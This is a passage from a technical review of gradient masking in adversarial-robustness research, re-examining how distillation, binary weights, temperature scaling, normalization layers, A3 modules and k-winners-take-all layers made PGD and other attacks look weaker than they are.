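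Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on differences between logits, succeeded on every distilled network they tried, under the L0, L2 and L∞ distance metrics. They retrained the MNIST network at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and the average L2 distance to an adversarial example (a correlation of −0.05). Adversarial images made to fool an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one if the ordinary network misclassified them with high enough confidence.

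Distillation may still have had some effect on CIFAR-10, where the average L2 distance for randomly chosen target classes rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal. Both figures are upper limits on the true distance, so the boundary could be slightly farther away, or the attack could have searched slightly less efficiently.

### Networks with binary weights

Large logits can also arise by accident. Gupta and Ajanthan studied the most extreme quantized networks, in which every weight is −1 or 1. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with PGD at 8/255 and 20 random restarts. A full-precision VGG-16, a standard image network, fell to 0% accuracy. The version with binary weights kept 38.49%, and the version with binary weights and activations kept 59.26%.

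Two further test results were suspicious. Adding PGD steps did not make the attack on a binary ResNet-18 more successful. Adversarial images made on a full-precision network also fooled the binary networks more often than images made from the binary networks' own gradients, although an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it.

To address this, they multiplied the logits by a constant β during the attack, and they devised two ways to choose it. Network Jacobian scaling sets β to one divided by the average singular value of the Jacobian, so that the scaled Jacobian, on average, neither stretches nor shrinks a signal. It then keeps β low enough that the true class's probability is at most 0.99. By their formula, with ten classes, that holds if the highest and lowest scaled logits differ by less than about 6.8.

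Hessian norm scaling chooses the β that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image. It computes the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels and maximizes the sum of the squared entries over β. This sum vanishes when β is zero and when β is so large that the softmax saturates, so a simple search over β finds the peak in between.

| Accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, one random start | Ordinary PGD | With Jacobian scaling | With Hessian scaling |
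|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights, adversarially trained | 41.29 | 39.35 | 39.34 |

The adversarially trained network in the last row serves as a control. Rescaling removed all the apparent robustness of the ordinarily trained binary networks, but reduced that of the adversarially trained one by only about two points. The robustness it gained from adversarial training therefore did not come mainly from the scale of its logits.

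A gradient-free attack would have been a less reliable check here. On a ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations, Square Attack, the query-based attack in AutoAttack, left 21.45% accuracy, while PGD with rescaled logits left less than 0.1%. Gupta and Ajanthan also found no gradient masking in binary networks for the much larger ImageNet dataset. Those networks usually keep their first and last layers at full precision and multiply the signal by a scale factor in several layers, which fits the view that poor scaling was the problem.

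### Overconfident text classifiers

The same problem affects TextFooler, an attack that doesn't use gradients, on the film-review classifier whose logits Raina and colleagues rescaled. TextFooler ranks the words in a review by their influence on the output and tries to replace the most influential first. Raina and colleagues compared the rankings for the original and the overconfident model, which make identical decisions, and found an average correlation of only 0.29. With two classes, changing the temperature cannot reorder the words in exact arithmetic, so the rankings probably differed because most of the scores had rounded to nearly the same value.

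They made that model overconfident on purpose, but training can also make a model overconfident unintentionally. Some methods divide the gradient by its length before every update to the weights. An otherwise ordinary model trained this way assigned an average probability of 99.96% to its predicted class, and its accuracy under TextFooler was 47.22%. Danskin's descent direction, a published form of adversarial training that includes this step, reached 56.54% accuracy under the same attack.

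To undo the effect, the attacker recalibrates a private copy of the model, using the temperature at which its probabilities best fit a set of labelled reviews. Accuracy then fell to 18.79% for the ordinary model and 18.36% for the published method, close to the original classifier's 17.82%. This calibration did not work for underconfident models, so Raina and colleagues searched directly for the temperature that made the attack most effective. A transfer test would have missed most of the problem, since the Danskin model still had 52.47% accuracy on TextFooler examples made on the original classifier.

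### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also claim that a high temperature during training gives some real robustness. They trained the same classifier at a temperature of 200 and recalibrated it before every attack, so that the scale of the logits could not explain the result. Accuracy rose from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler, and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, which misspells words. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by about one point. Combining the high temperature with several kinds of adversarial training also improved robustness, except against an attack whose examples were already in the training data.

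They argue that a high temperature forces the network to push the logits of different classes further apart, which makes the prediction harder to change. But a larger gap between logits doesn't necessarily mean that an input must change more to alter the prediction. The measured accuracies are better evidence, though they come from four attacks that search by trial and error, and a better search might find more adversarial examples. A modest, real gain in robustness seems plausible.

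Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, report a far larger effect for images. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at various temperatures and attacked it at a temperature of 1, with a budget of 8/255:

| Training temperature | Clean accuracy (%) | Under 20-step PGD (%) | Under Carlini and Wagner's attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 |
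| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 |

At a temperature of 100, PGD fooled the network on fewer than 1% of images. But the last column shows that robust accuracy is at most 37.32%, and the true figure is probably lower. On the network trained at a temperature of 1, accuracy was 19.19% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0% under PGD, so Carlini and Wagner's attack was not running at full strength.

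Attacking at a temperature of 1 shrinks the gradients of a network trained at 100, although Xuan and colleagues argue that it keeps them from shrinking. Defensive distillation produces its oversized logits in the same way, by training at a high temperature and deploying at 1, and an attacker would need to divide those logits by 100 to recover the scale used in training. Xuan and colleagues also found that PGD left the logits of these networks almost unchanged. They interpret this as stability, but an attack with no useful gradient would also leave the logits almost unchanged.

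Their own explanation of the mechanism supports the same conclusion. They write that in a network trained at a high temperature, the wrong classes are about equally far from the image's internal representation, so the PGD gradient is weak and points towards all of them at once. They concede that the network does not resist targeted attacks, which aim at one wrong class. They also set aside two of AutoAttack's components, the normalized logit loss and FAB, because these select their own target class. But a successful targeted attack still causes a misclassification, and it does not help the network's user that untargeted PGD would have failed.

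Xuan and colleagues report no results for AutoAttack, any query attack or PGD with rescaled logits. Any of these could have exposed masking, and rescaling the logits takes only one extra division. Without such results, the 94.29% is best read as a failure of PGD. Their preliminary experiment with adversarial training is more credible because the gain is modest. Using a temperature of 70 for the clean images in training raised accuracy under PGD from 42.63% to 49.16%, but they again tested only with PGD.

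### The curvature of the response curve

The shape of a response curve may still affect robustness in ways that have nothing to do with hiding the gradient. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the curve bends at zero in adversarially trained networks, and measured accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. One of their curves is

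$$\sigma(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}},$$

which is close to zero for large negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones. Its largest second derivative is α/2, at zero, so a larger α gives a sharper bend. ReLU is the limiting case, with an infinitely sharp corner.

Robust accuracy rose and then fell as the bend became sharper, peaking where the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. Below about 15, curves from all three families tested had nearly the same accuracy at a given maximum second derivative. The peak stayed in that range for a larger network, for other adversarial training methods and for CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the curve above with a maximum second derivative of 7 reached 54.79% robust accuracy, against 51.37% for ReLU and 51.69% for GELU, a common smooth alternative. Clean accuracy also rose, from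 85.23% with ReLU to 87.24%.

This result is better evidence of robustness than a high score under PGD, because AutoAttack includes a loss that ignores the scale of the logits and an attack that uses no gradients. Simple rescaling is therefore an unlikely explanation. For positive inputs, the activation curve does not level off, so it should block gradients no more than ReLU does. The gain is also only about three points on top of adversarial training, whereas the masked networks gained 50 points or more over undefended networks.

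Curvature does not explain everything. ELU is also smooth and has a larger maximum second derivative than GELU, but it reached only 43.11%. Yu and colleagues trained one network per setting and tuned the curvature of their own activation functions but not of the standard ones, so part of the three-point lead may come from chance and selection. They suggest that moderate curvature helps training find weights where the loss surface is flatter, and other researchers have linked flatness to better performance on new adversarial examples. They measured flatness in networks without adversarial training, so its link to robust accuracy is only a correlation across two different sets of networks.

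## Normalizing layers: divisive, batch and layer normalization

A saturating unit's slope depends only on its own input. In a normalizing layer, a unit's slope also depends on how active other units are, so the layer can change the gradient's direction as well as its length.

### Dividing by the activity of other units

Neurons in the visual cortex respond more strongly as the contrast of an image rises, but the response levels off, and activity in neighbouring neurons reduces it. Divisive normalization began as a model of these effects. A review, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), reports that neuron models with this kind of division mostly fit the recorded data well, and that some researchers consider it a standard operation of the mammalian visual cortex. One common form is

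$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{n_i(x)}, \qquad n_i(x) = c + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j^2}.$$

Here $x_i$ is a unit's response before normalization. The weights $w_{ij}$ determine which units count towards its divisor, and the constant $c$ keeps the divisor above zero. The Jacobian of the layer is

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{n_i} - \frac{x_i}{n_i^2}\,\frac{\partial n_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

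The first term scales changes in every direction by $1/n_i$. The second term suppresses changes along the current pattern of activity. If all units share the divisor $n = c + \lVert x \rVert$, the layer multiplies a change at right angles to the pattern by $1/n$ and a change along the pattern by only $c/n^2$. With $c = 1$ and an activity vector of length 5, these factors are 1/6 and 1/36. Raising an image's contrast increases every unit's activity by the same factor. This is a change along the pattern, so it has little effect on the output.

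*Image Segmentation via Divisive Normalization* (2024) reports that in trained networks, too, a unit's gain fell as its neighbours became more active, and that predictions varied less when the environment changed.

### A shared divisor turns the gradient

Suppose that a layer divides every logit by the same positive number $n(x)$. Dividing a hidden layer's activities by $n(x)$ has the same effect if only a linear readout without a bias follows. The margin $m(x)$ becomes $m/n$, which has the same sign as $m$, so every prediction and the whole decision boundary stay as they were. The gradient of the margin, however, becomes

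$$\nabla\!\left(\frac{m}{n}\right) = \frac{\nabla m}{n} - \frac{m\,\nabla n}{n^2}.$$

The first term is the original gradient, scaled down. The second term turns the gradient by an amount that depends on the margin $m$. On the boundary $m$ is zero, so the second term vanishes and the gradient has its original direction.

A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Let $m = x_1$, so that the boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 0$, and let $n = 1 + \lVert x \rVert$. At the point (3, 4), the divisor is 6 and its gradient is (0.6, 0.8). Without the layer, the margin's gradient is (1, 0), which is perpendicular to the boundary. With the layer it is

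$$\frac{(1, 0)}{6} - \frac{3\,(0.6,\ 0.8)}{36} \approx (0.117,\ -0.067).$$

The gradient is now about an eighth of its former length and points about 30 degrees away from its former direction, but the boundary is still 3 units away. An attack that follows this gradient in a straight line has to travel 3.46 units to cross the boundary, because it moves partly sideways. Increasing $x_2$ raises the divisor, which lowers the normalized margin without bringing the point closer to the boundary. The usual first estimate of boundary distance, the margin divided by the length of its gradient, is 3.72, which is 24% more than the true distance of 3 units.

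An attack that recomputes the gradient at every step largely corrects for this, since the turn in the gradient shrinks with the margin. An L∞ attack is just as effective in this example, because it moves each coordinate by the full budget and the sign for $x_1$ is still right. For a linear margin with weights $w_i$, the layer reverses the sign of a gradient entry only if $w_i$ has the same sign as $\partial n/\partial x_i$ and is smaller in magnitude than $m/n$ times that derivative. The attack therefore gets the sign wrong first on the coordinates that matter least to the decision.

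An attacker who knows about the layer can avoid the problem by treating $n$ as a constant in the backward pass. The gradient is then $\nabla m / n$, which has the right direction everywhere. A shared divisor alone is therefore a weak form of masking. However, a very large divisor could make the gradient too small for attacks that use its length.

### When normalization moves the boundary

Adding a bias after the layer changes the result. If the normalized margin is $x_1/n - 0.3$, the boundary moves from the line $x_1 = 0.3$ to the curve $x_1 = 0.3\,(1 + \lVert x \rVert)$, which bends towards larger $x_1$ as the inputs grow. The point (3, 4) is 2.7 units from the line but about 1.34 from the curve, so normalization has made this input less robust. It has made inputs on the other side of the boundary more robust.

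The boundary also moves if units have different divisors. Suppose two classes have scores of 3 and 2. Dividing these by 6 and 3 gives 0.5 and 0.67, so the prediction switches to the second class. Most biologically inspired layers pool over a local neighbourhood, so their units have different divisors, and later layers mix the units' outputs.

Retraining has the largest effect in practice. A network trained with a normalizing layer learns different weights from one trained without it, so its decision boundary is different even if the layer uses a single shared divisor. Part of the difference comes from the layer's Jacobian, which changes the gradients used in training. *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* reports that centring the gradients (subtracting their mean) was enough to match the performance of layer normalization on its task, whereas normalizing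 activity in the forward pass alone was not. A comparison between two separately trained networks therefore mixes the effects of new weights and a changed gradient. Switching the division on and off while keeping the weights fixed separates the two effects.

### Batch normalization and layer normalization

Most image networks already contain a normalizing layer of some kind, and *Normalizing the Normalizers* treats the common ones as special cases of divisive normalization. Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, write them with a single formula,

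$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance over some set of activations, and the small constant ε (not the perturbation budget here) prevents division by zero. Batch normalization averages each channel, or feature map, over all the images processed together and over all positions in them. Layer normalization averages over all the channels and positions of one image. Both then multiply the result by a learned scale γ and add a learned shift β.

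This difference matters most after training. Batch normalization usually keeps running averages $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ during training and uses those stored numbers at test time. If the layer follows a linear map $Wx + b$, the output is

$$\frac{\gamma\,(Wx + b - \hat\mu)}{\hat\sigma} + \beta = \frac{\gamma W}{\hat\sigma}\,x + \left(\frac{\gamma\,(b - \hat\mu)}{\hat\sigma} + \beta\right),$$

which is another linear map plus a constant. Anyone can fold the layer into the weights before it and get an ordinary network with the same outputs and the same gradients. Test-time batch normalization therefore cannot turn the gradient in the way that an input-dependent divisor does. Like any other weights, it can still make the logits large enough to saturate the softmax.

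Some other normalizing methods also stay fixed from one test image to the next. *Convolutional Normalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that computes its correction from the layer's weights rather than its activity, so it too is a fixed linear map. In *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, Eftekhari and Papyan (2025) add a curve that makes each unit's activations closer to normally distributed. When they combine it with batch normalization, they also use stored training values at test time, so the curve does not change between test images. Their robustness claim concerns random perturbations.

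Layer normalization does depend on the input at test time. Leaving out γ, β and the small constant, its Jacobian for $N$ units is

$$J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - \frac{1}{N}\,\hat{x}\hat{x}^\top\right).$$

The subtracted terms make the derivative zero in two directions, a uniform shift of all units and a change in the strength of the current pattern. Moving along either direction leaves the output unchanged, so the zero derivative is not masking.

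The layer cancels any overall scale, so multiplying its input $x$ by 10 leaves the output unchanged. It also multiplies σ by 10, which makes the gradient ten times smaller, as the rescaling that weakens an attack would. But here the distance to the decision boundary grows too. If $x$ and $10x$ always get the same prediction, scaling any point on the boundary by 10 gives another point on the boundary, so $10x$ is ten times as far from the boundary as $x$ is. The smaller gradient therefore accurately reflects a larger distance, at least when both are measured at the layer's input.

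An attacker changes the pixels, however, and the effect can cancel in the pixel gradient. Multiplying the weights before the layer by 10 shrinks the layer's derivative tenfold, but the larger weights compensate exactly, so neither the pixel gradient nor the decision boundary changes. Layer normalization therefore prevents the size of the weights before it from masking the gradient. It does not limit its own γ or the readout weights, which can still inflate the logits.

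Treating the mean and variance as constants in the backward pass helped the attacker with a shared divisor, but it gives the wrong gradient for a layer like this. An example is the small convolutional network in *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026), which adds a fixed rule modelled on the Game of Life to each layer. The network's first layer normalizes the image, and the backward pass holds the image's statistics fixed, so the computed derivative for a change of contrast is nonzero when it should be zero. Cohen and Gilmore measured accuracy under random pixel noise, which requires no gradient, so the approximation does not affect those results. An adversarial test of the network would need the exact gradient as well.

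### Divisive normalization in image networks

*Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) suggests in a footnote that adversarial examples could be used to evaluate normalization. Much of the later work has measured other benefits. *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet* reports that adding divisive normalization to all five of the network's convolutional layers generally raised accuracy on ordinary images by one or two percentage points. *Bio-inspired learnable divisive normalization for ANNs* reports that a learned version led to units whose tuning does not depend on contrast, as in the visual cortex.

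Other researchers tested common corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and compression. In *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, Cirincione, Verrier and colleagues (2022) added divisive normalization to a VOneNet, a network whose first layers simulate the primary visual cortex (V1). The modified network's accuracy on corrupted images was 18% higher, in relative terms, than the standard network's, with almost no loss on clean images.

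*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) simulates the retina and the relay station between it and the cortex in a front end for a CNN. The front end divides by local brightness and, in one of its pathways, by local contrast. On a set of small images with 75 kinds of corruption, it improved a ResNet-18's accuracy by a relative 12.7%, and by 18.1% when a simulated V1 followed it.

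Gradient masking cannot explain gains in robustness to corruptions such as fog, because these corruptions are generated without using the network's gradients. However, neither study tested its networks against adversarial attacks, and a network that classifies foggy images correctly may still have adversarial examples very close to a clean image.

The same team later attacked a larger version in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025). They trained it on the full ImageNet dataset and ran 64 steps of PGD on 5,000 images, with four perturbation budgets in each of three norms. They also ran controls for gradient masking based on published recommendations, which makes theirs the most careful of these tests. Their headline gain of 9.3% is an average over attacks, corruptions and unusual renderings such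 as sketches, so it doesn't measure adversarial robustness alone.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from normalization. Piper and colleagues trained a variant without the contrast normalization, but attacked it and the other variants only at the two smallest budgets in each norm. In L∞ these are 1/1020 and 1/255, far below the 8/255 usually used for small photographs. The front end also adds random noise to its responses, which is a separate source of masking.

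Mohammed, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Non-Classical Receptive Fields of the Primary Visual Cortex into CNNs*, combined division by surrounding activity with injected noise. They report much higher accuracy than existing networks under PGD on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They describe performance under Carlini and Wagner's attack as relatively strong overall, and their networks beat every baseline under the stronger variants of that attack on the ImageNet subset. Carlini and Wagner's attack works on the logits, so a saturated softmax is unlikely to explain these results, but the injected noise could weaken both attacks. They report no averaging over the noise, no transfer or query attack and no other check for gradient masking, so their results do not yet show that the decision boundary moved.

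### Does batch normalization make networks more vulnerable?

Batch normalization, by contrast, seems to reduce robustness. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) found in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that it lowered robustness to small adversarial perturbations and to noise by double-digit percentages on five standard datasets.

A successful attack on a network with batch normalization reveals a real vulnerability, so gradient masking could distort this comparison only by making the network without batch normalization look more robust than it is. The noise results are evidence against this, because random noise does not depend on a gradient. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) also reports that removing batch normalization layers raised adversarial robustness but noticeably lowered test accuracy.

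Researchers disagree about the cause. Galloway and colleagues blamed a tilt in the decision boundary. The layer divides each channel by its spread, which amplifies channels that vary little between images. A network that relies on such channels could be easy to fool with small changes. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, blamed the stored averages. They argued that training computes these averages from clean images, and an attack shifts the activations so that the averages no longer match them.

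To test this, they replaced the stored averages with the mean and variance of the attacked test images themselves, in batches of 128, without retraining anything:

| Accuracy (%), clean / under PGD | Budget (L∞) | Stored averages | Test-batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.2 / 7.7 | 99.1 / 69.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 92.1 / 23.1 | 87.2 / 46.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 68.9 / 7.3 | 58.7 / 18.5 |
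| ImageNet | 0.008 | 62.7 / 4.4 | 63.5 / 19.0 |

Awais and colleagues concluded that the vulnerability due to batch normalization disappears. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of 46.6% is well above the 29.0% of a network trained without normalization. But they do not say whether the attack differentiated through the test-batch statistics, and the result depends on whether it did.

When batch normalization uses test-batch statistics, each image affects the mean and variance, and therefore the output for all 128 images. An attack that computes its gradients with the stored averages targets a different function from the one being tested. An attack that uses the test-batch statistics but treats them as constants misses part of the gradient. Only an attack that differentiates through the statistics follows the network's true gradient, and an attacker who controls the whole batch could use that gradient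 to choose perturbations that work together.

The protection also depends on the other images in the batch. If an attacker changes one image in a batch of 128, the other 127 clean images largely determine the statistics, which should stay close to the stored averages. The network would then behave almost as it does with those averages, and most of the gain should vanish. Using small batches would not help, since Awais and colleagues found that the network's accuracy collapses on them. Their experiment supports the idea that attacks shift the activations, but it is weak evidence that a single image's adversarial examples have moved further away from it.

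Their comparison with other layers avoids these problems because none of the alternatives uses batch statistics at test time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 23.8% with batch normalization, 29.0% with no normalization, 30.1% with layer normalization and 39.0% with Fixup, a weight initialization method that makes normalization unnecessary. Awais and colleagues write that the alternatives always do better than batch normalization, but under Carlini and Wagner's attack, accuracy was 17.9% with Fixup and 23.7% with batch normalization.

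They also proposed a replacement, RobustNorm, which divides by the range of the activations in the batch (the largest minus the smallest) raised to a power, usually 0.2. In a 38-layer network, accuracy under PGD rose from 20.8% to 72.3%, but under Carlini and Wagner's attack it rose only from 12.7% to 29.2%. The uneven gain is suspicious, even though the two attacks limit the perturbation in different ways and their figures are not directly comparable.

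RobustNorm could plausibly mask gradients in two ways. Its divisor still comes from the test batch. It also shrinks large activations very little, dividing by only about 2.3 (60 to the power 0.2) when the range is 60, so the network may produce logits large enough to saturate the softmax. Repeating PGD with rescaled logits and a full gradient through the range would test both possibilities, but the published results include neither test.

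Ivolgina and colleagues improve the estimates of the mean and variance with a method from classical statistics that pulls the separate channel estimates towards a common value. They prove that this lowers the estimates' average error when the data are perturbed. However, the proof models an attack as random noise with a mean of zero, whereas an attacker chooses the perturbation that does the most damage. More accurate estimates may help, but the proof does not cover the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

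### Activation amplification and attenuation

A module called A3 makes it possible to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the layer. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) add it to adversarially trained networks in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. The module rescales each channel by a factor that depends on how active all the channels are.

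The module first computes a mask $m_c$ for each channel, which is close to 0 or 1. It then adds up the absolute activations over all channels to get $s_1$, and over the masked channels alone to get $s_2$, and compares them:

$$f = \frac{\ln(1 + s_2)}{\ln(1 + s_1)}.$$

The module multiplies channels with a mask of 1 by $1 - f$ and channels with a mask of 0 by $f$. If $f$ is 0.9, it reduces the masked channels to a tenth of their activity and the others to nine tenths. Since the factors differ between channels, the module can move the decision boundary. During training, the network also computes an amplified version, with factors above 1, which the training loss uses as a negative example.

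Gonçalves and colleagues wanted to avoid gradient masking, so they used a smooth mask instead of a hard selection of the strongest activations. But the mask is a sigmoid with a temperature of 0.1, which makes it ten times steeper than a standard sigmoid. Ignoring the random noise in its formula, the mask is 0.99995 at an input of 1, and its slope there is about 0.0005. The gradient therefore gives an attack almost no information about which changes would flip a mask.

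They report three checks on their ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell as PGD took more steps, up to 200, and as the budget grew to 64/255. The gradient-free Square Attack was weaker than the three gradient attacks in AutoAttack. A network with no usable gradient would probably have failed at least one check. The checks are much less sensitive to partial masking, which weakens an attack without stopping it.

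The team's own ablation, which switches off the rescaling but keeps the trained weights, is more informative:

| Accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini and Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.04 | 49.12 | 47.51 | 48.19 | 44.28 |
| Trained with A3, rescaling off | 85.11 | 51.56 | 48.87 | 51.62 | 46.72 |
| Trained with A3, rescaling on | 84.37 | 58.66 | 57.01 | 52.33 | 47.28 |

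Switching on the rescaling adds 7.1 points under 20-step PGD but only 0.7 under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the layer's own gain under PGD is therefore not robustness. The gap between 100-step PGD and AutoAttack supports this conclusion, since it is 3.2 points for the original network and 9.7 with the rescaling on.

Low confidence may be part of the reason. The module can only shrink activations, and the network's average confidence in its correct predictions on clean images fell from 84% to 71%. Gupta and Ajanthan saw a similar effect when they divided an adversarially trained network's logits by ten.

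Design choices that seemed important under PGD also made little difference under AutoAttack. Replacing the smooth mask with a hard threshold lowered accuracy from 58.66% to 52.23% under 20-step PGD, but only from 47.28% to 46.83% under AutoAttack. Replacing the logarithms in $f$ with a plain ratio, $s_2/s_1$, lowered accuracy by 6.7 points under PGD and 0.4 under AutoAttack. The differences under PGD mostly reflect how well PGD works on each version, though Gonçalves and colleagues took them as evidence for their design.

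A3 appears to bring some real robustness. Its total gain under AutoAttack is 3.0 points on the ResNet-18 in the table and 3.4 on a larger network. With the rescaling switched off, the ResNet-18 keeps 2.4 of its 3.0 points, so those 2.4 come from the weights learned during training. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the gains with the same form of adversarial training are smaller, at 1.8 and 1.6 points. Gonçalves and colleagues report no transfer attack and no attack that averages over the noise in the mask, and either could reduce the gain further.

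## Layers that keep only the strongest responses

A k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) layer makes the hard selection that Gonçalves and colleagues avoided. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng proposed it in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) as a defence that would leave an attacker with no useful gradient.

The layer imitates lateral inhibition, which is inhibition between neighbouring neurons. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes how this inhibition makes the strongest response stand out and can produce winner-take-all behaviour in the cortex.

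### How the winner changes

For a layer with $N$ activities $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the rule is

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Because layers differ in size, Xiao and colleagues use one sparsity ratio γ for the whole network and set each layer's $k$ to γN, rounded down, where N is the number of units in the layer. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 1,000 units keeps 100. In a convolutional layer, the $k$ largest activations are selected across all channels and positions together.

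ReLU also outputs many zeros, but whether a unit is on depends only on its own input, and its output falls to zero without a jump. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small group of units, so the layer has fewer outputs than inputs. Its output does not jump when one unit overtakes another, because their values are equal at that point. Local winner-take-all (LWTA) also keeps the largest value in each group, but it leaves that value in its original position and sets the others to zero. The next layer has different weights for each position, so its weighted sums jump when the winner changes. k-WTA has the same kind of jump, but treats the whole layer as one group.

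Suppose four units have activities of 3, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.5, and $k$ is 2. The layer outputs (3, 2.01, 0, 0). If the margin is the sum of these outputs weighted by (0.5, 1, −1, 0), it is 3.51. Raising the third unit's activity by 0.02 puts it above the second, so the output becomes (3, 0, 2.02, 0). The margin falls to −0.52, which changes the prediction. With ReLU, the same change would lower the margin from 1.51 to 1.49.

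When unit $j$ replaces unit $i$, both have the same activity $x^*$, so the next layer's input jumps by $(W_j - W_i)\,x^*$, where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights on the two units. In the example, this is (−1 − 1) × 2.01, or −4.02. A smaller γ makes the jumps larger, because the units near the cutoff are then more active.

The gradient does not reflect the jump. Before the swap, the third unit's output is zero, so the margin's derivative with respect to that unit's input is also zero. The gradient is (0.5, 1, 0, 0), and dividing the margin by the sum of these entries gives an estimated L∞ distance to the boundary of 2.34, measured at the layer's input. The true distance is about 0.005, because lowering the second unit's input and raising the third's by slightly more than 0.005 each swaps them.

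### The case for k-WTA

Xiao and colleagues wanted a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated", so the defence depends entirely on those examples being hard for an attacker to find.

As long as the winners in every layer stay the same, the network's logits are a linear function of the pixels and have an ordinary gradient. When a winner changes, the network switches to a different linear function and the logits jump. The gradient describes only the region where the current winners hold, so it is of little use if these regions are much smaller than the perturbation budget.

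Xiao and colleagues proved that the pieces are small in a wide layer. Take a layer with random Gaussian weights, no biases, $m$ inputs and $l$ units. Let $d(x, x')$ be the distance between two inputs after discounting any difference in overall scale, since multiplying an input by a positive number does not change the ranking of the units. With high probability, every $x'$ for which $d(x, x')^2 / \lVert x \rVert_2^2$ is at least β has different winners from $x$, provided that the width is at least of the order of

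$$\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}.$$

Halving β therefore takes slightly more than twice the width. In a deep network, a changed winner in an early layer can also change the winners in every later layer.

The theorem covers one layer before training. It shows that the winners change, but it does not determine how far away the nearest misclassified image is. It also implies that, at a fixed width, a smaller γ makes the jumps larger but spaces them further apart. In the paper's experiments, accuracy under PGD rose as γ fell to about 0.1. Below that, accuracy dropped sharply with and without an attack.

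Such a network can be trained even though its loss also jumps as the weights change, and a second theorem suggests why. If the layer is wide enough, training images that point in different directions share no winners, so training can fit the weights for one image without disturbing the others. In real networks the sets of winners overlap, but a small weight update changes the winners for only a few images. The training loss adds up many images, which hides the individual jumps. Xiao and colleagues reached γ = 0.1 without adversarial training by training at 0.2 first and then lowering γ in small steps.

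They also considered Athalye and colleagues' technique of substituting a smooth function in the backward pass, but knew of no smooth function close enough to k-WTA. They argued that even if one existed, the attacker would need it in every layer, and the errors would build up until any attack based on an estimated gradient failed. That conclusion is too broad, because an attacker can estimate a gradient without replacing any layer.

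Their own tests seemed to support the defence. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), they attacked ResNet-18 networks with PGD, PGD with momentum, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool. They also tried adversarial images made on another network. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Lowest accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
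| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9 | 0.0 |
| k-WTA, ordinary training | 89.3 | 13.1 |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.6 |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9 | 50.7 |

### Averaging the gradient over nearby images

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested the released k-WTA networks with γ = 0.1. They noted that the original attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They also noted that DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack had minimized L2 distance, although the budget was in L∞. The original evaluation included no query attacks, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also calls its transfer test weak.

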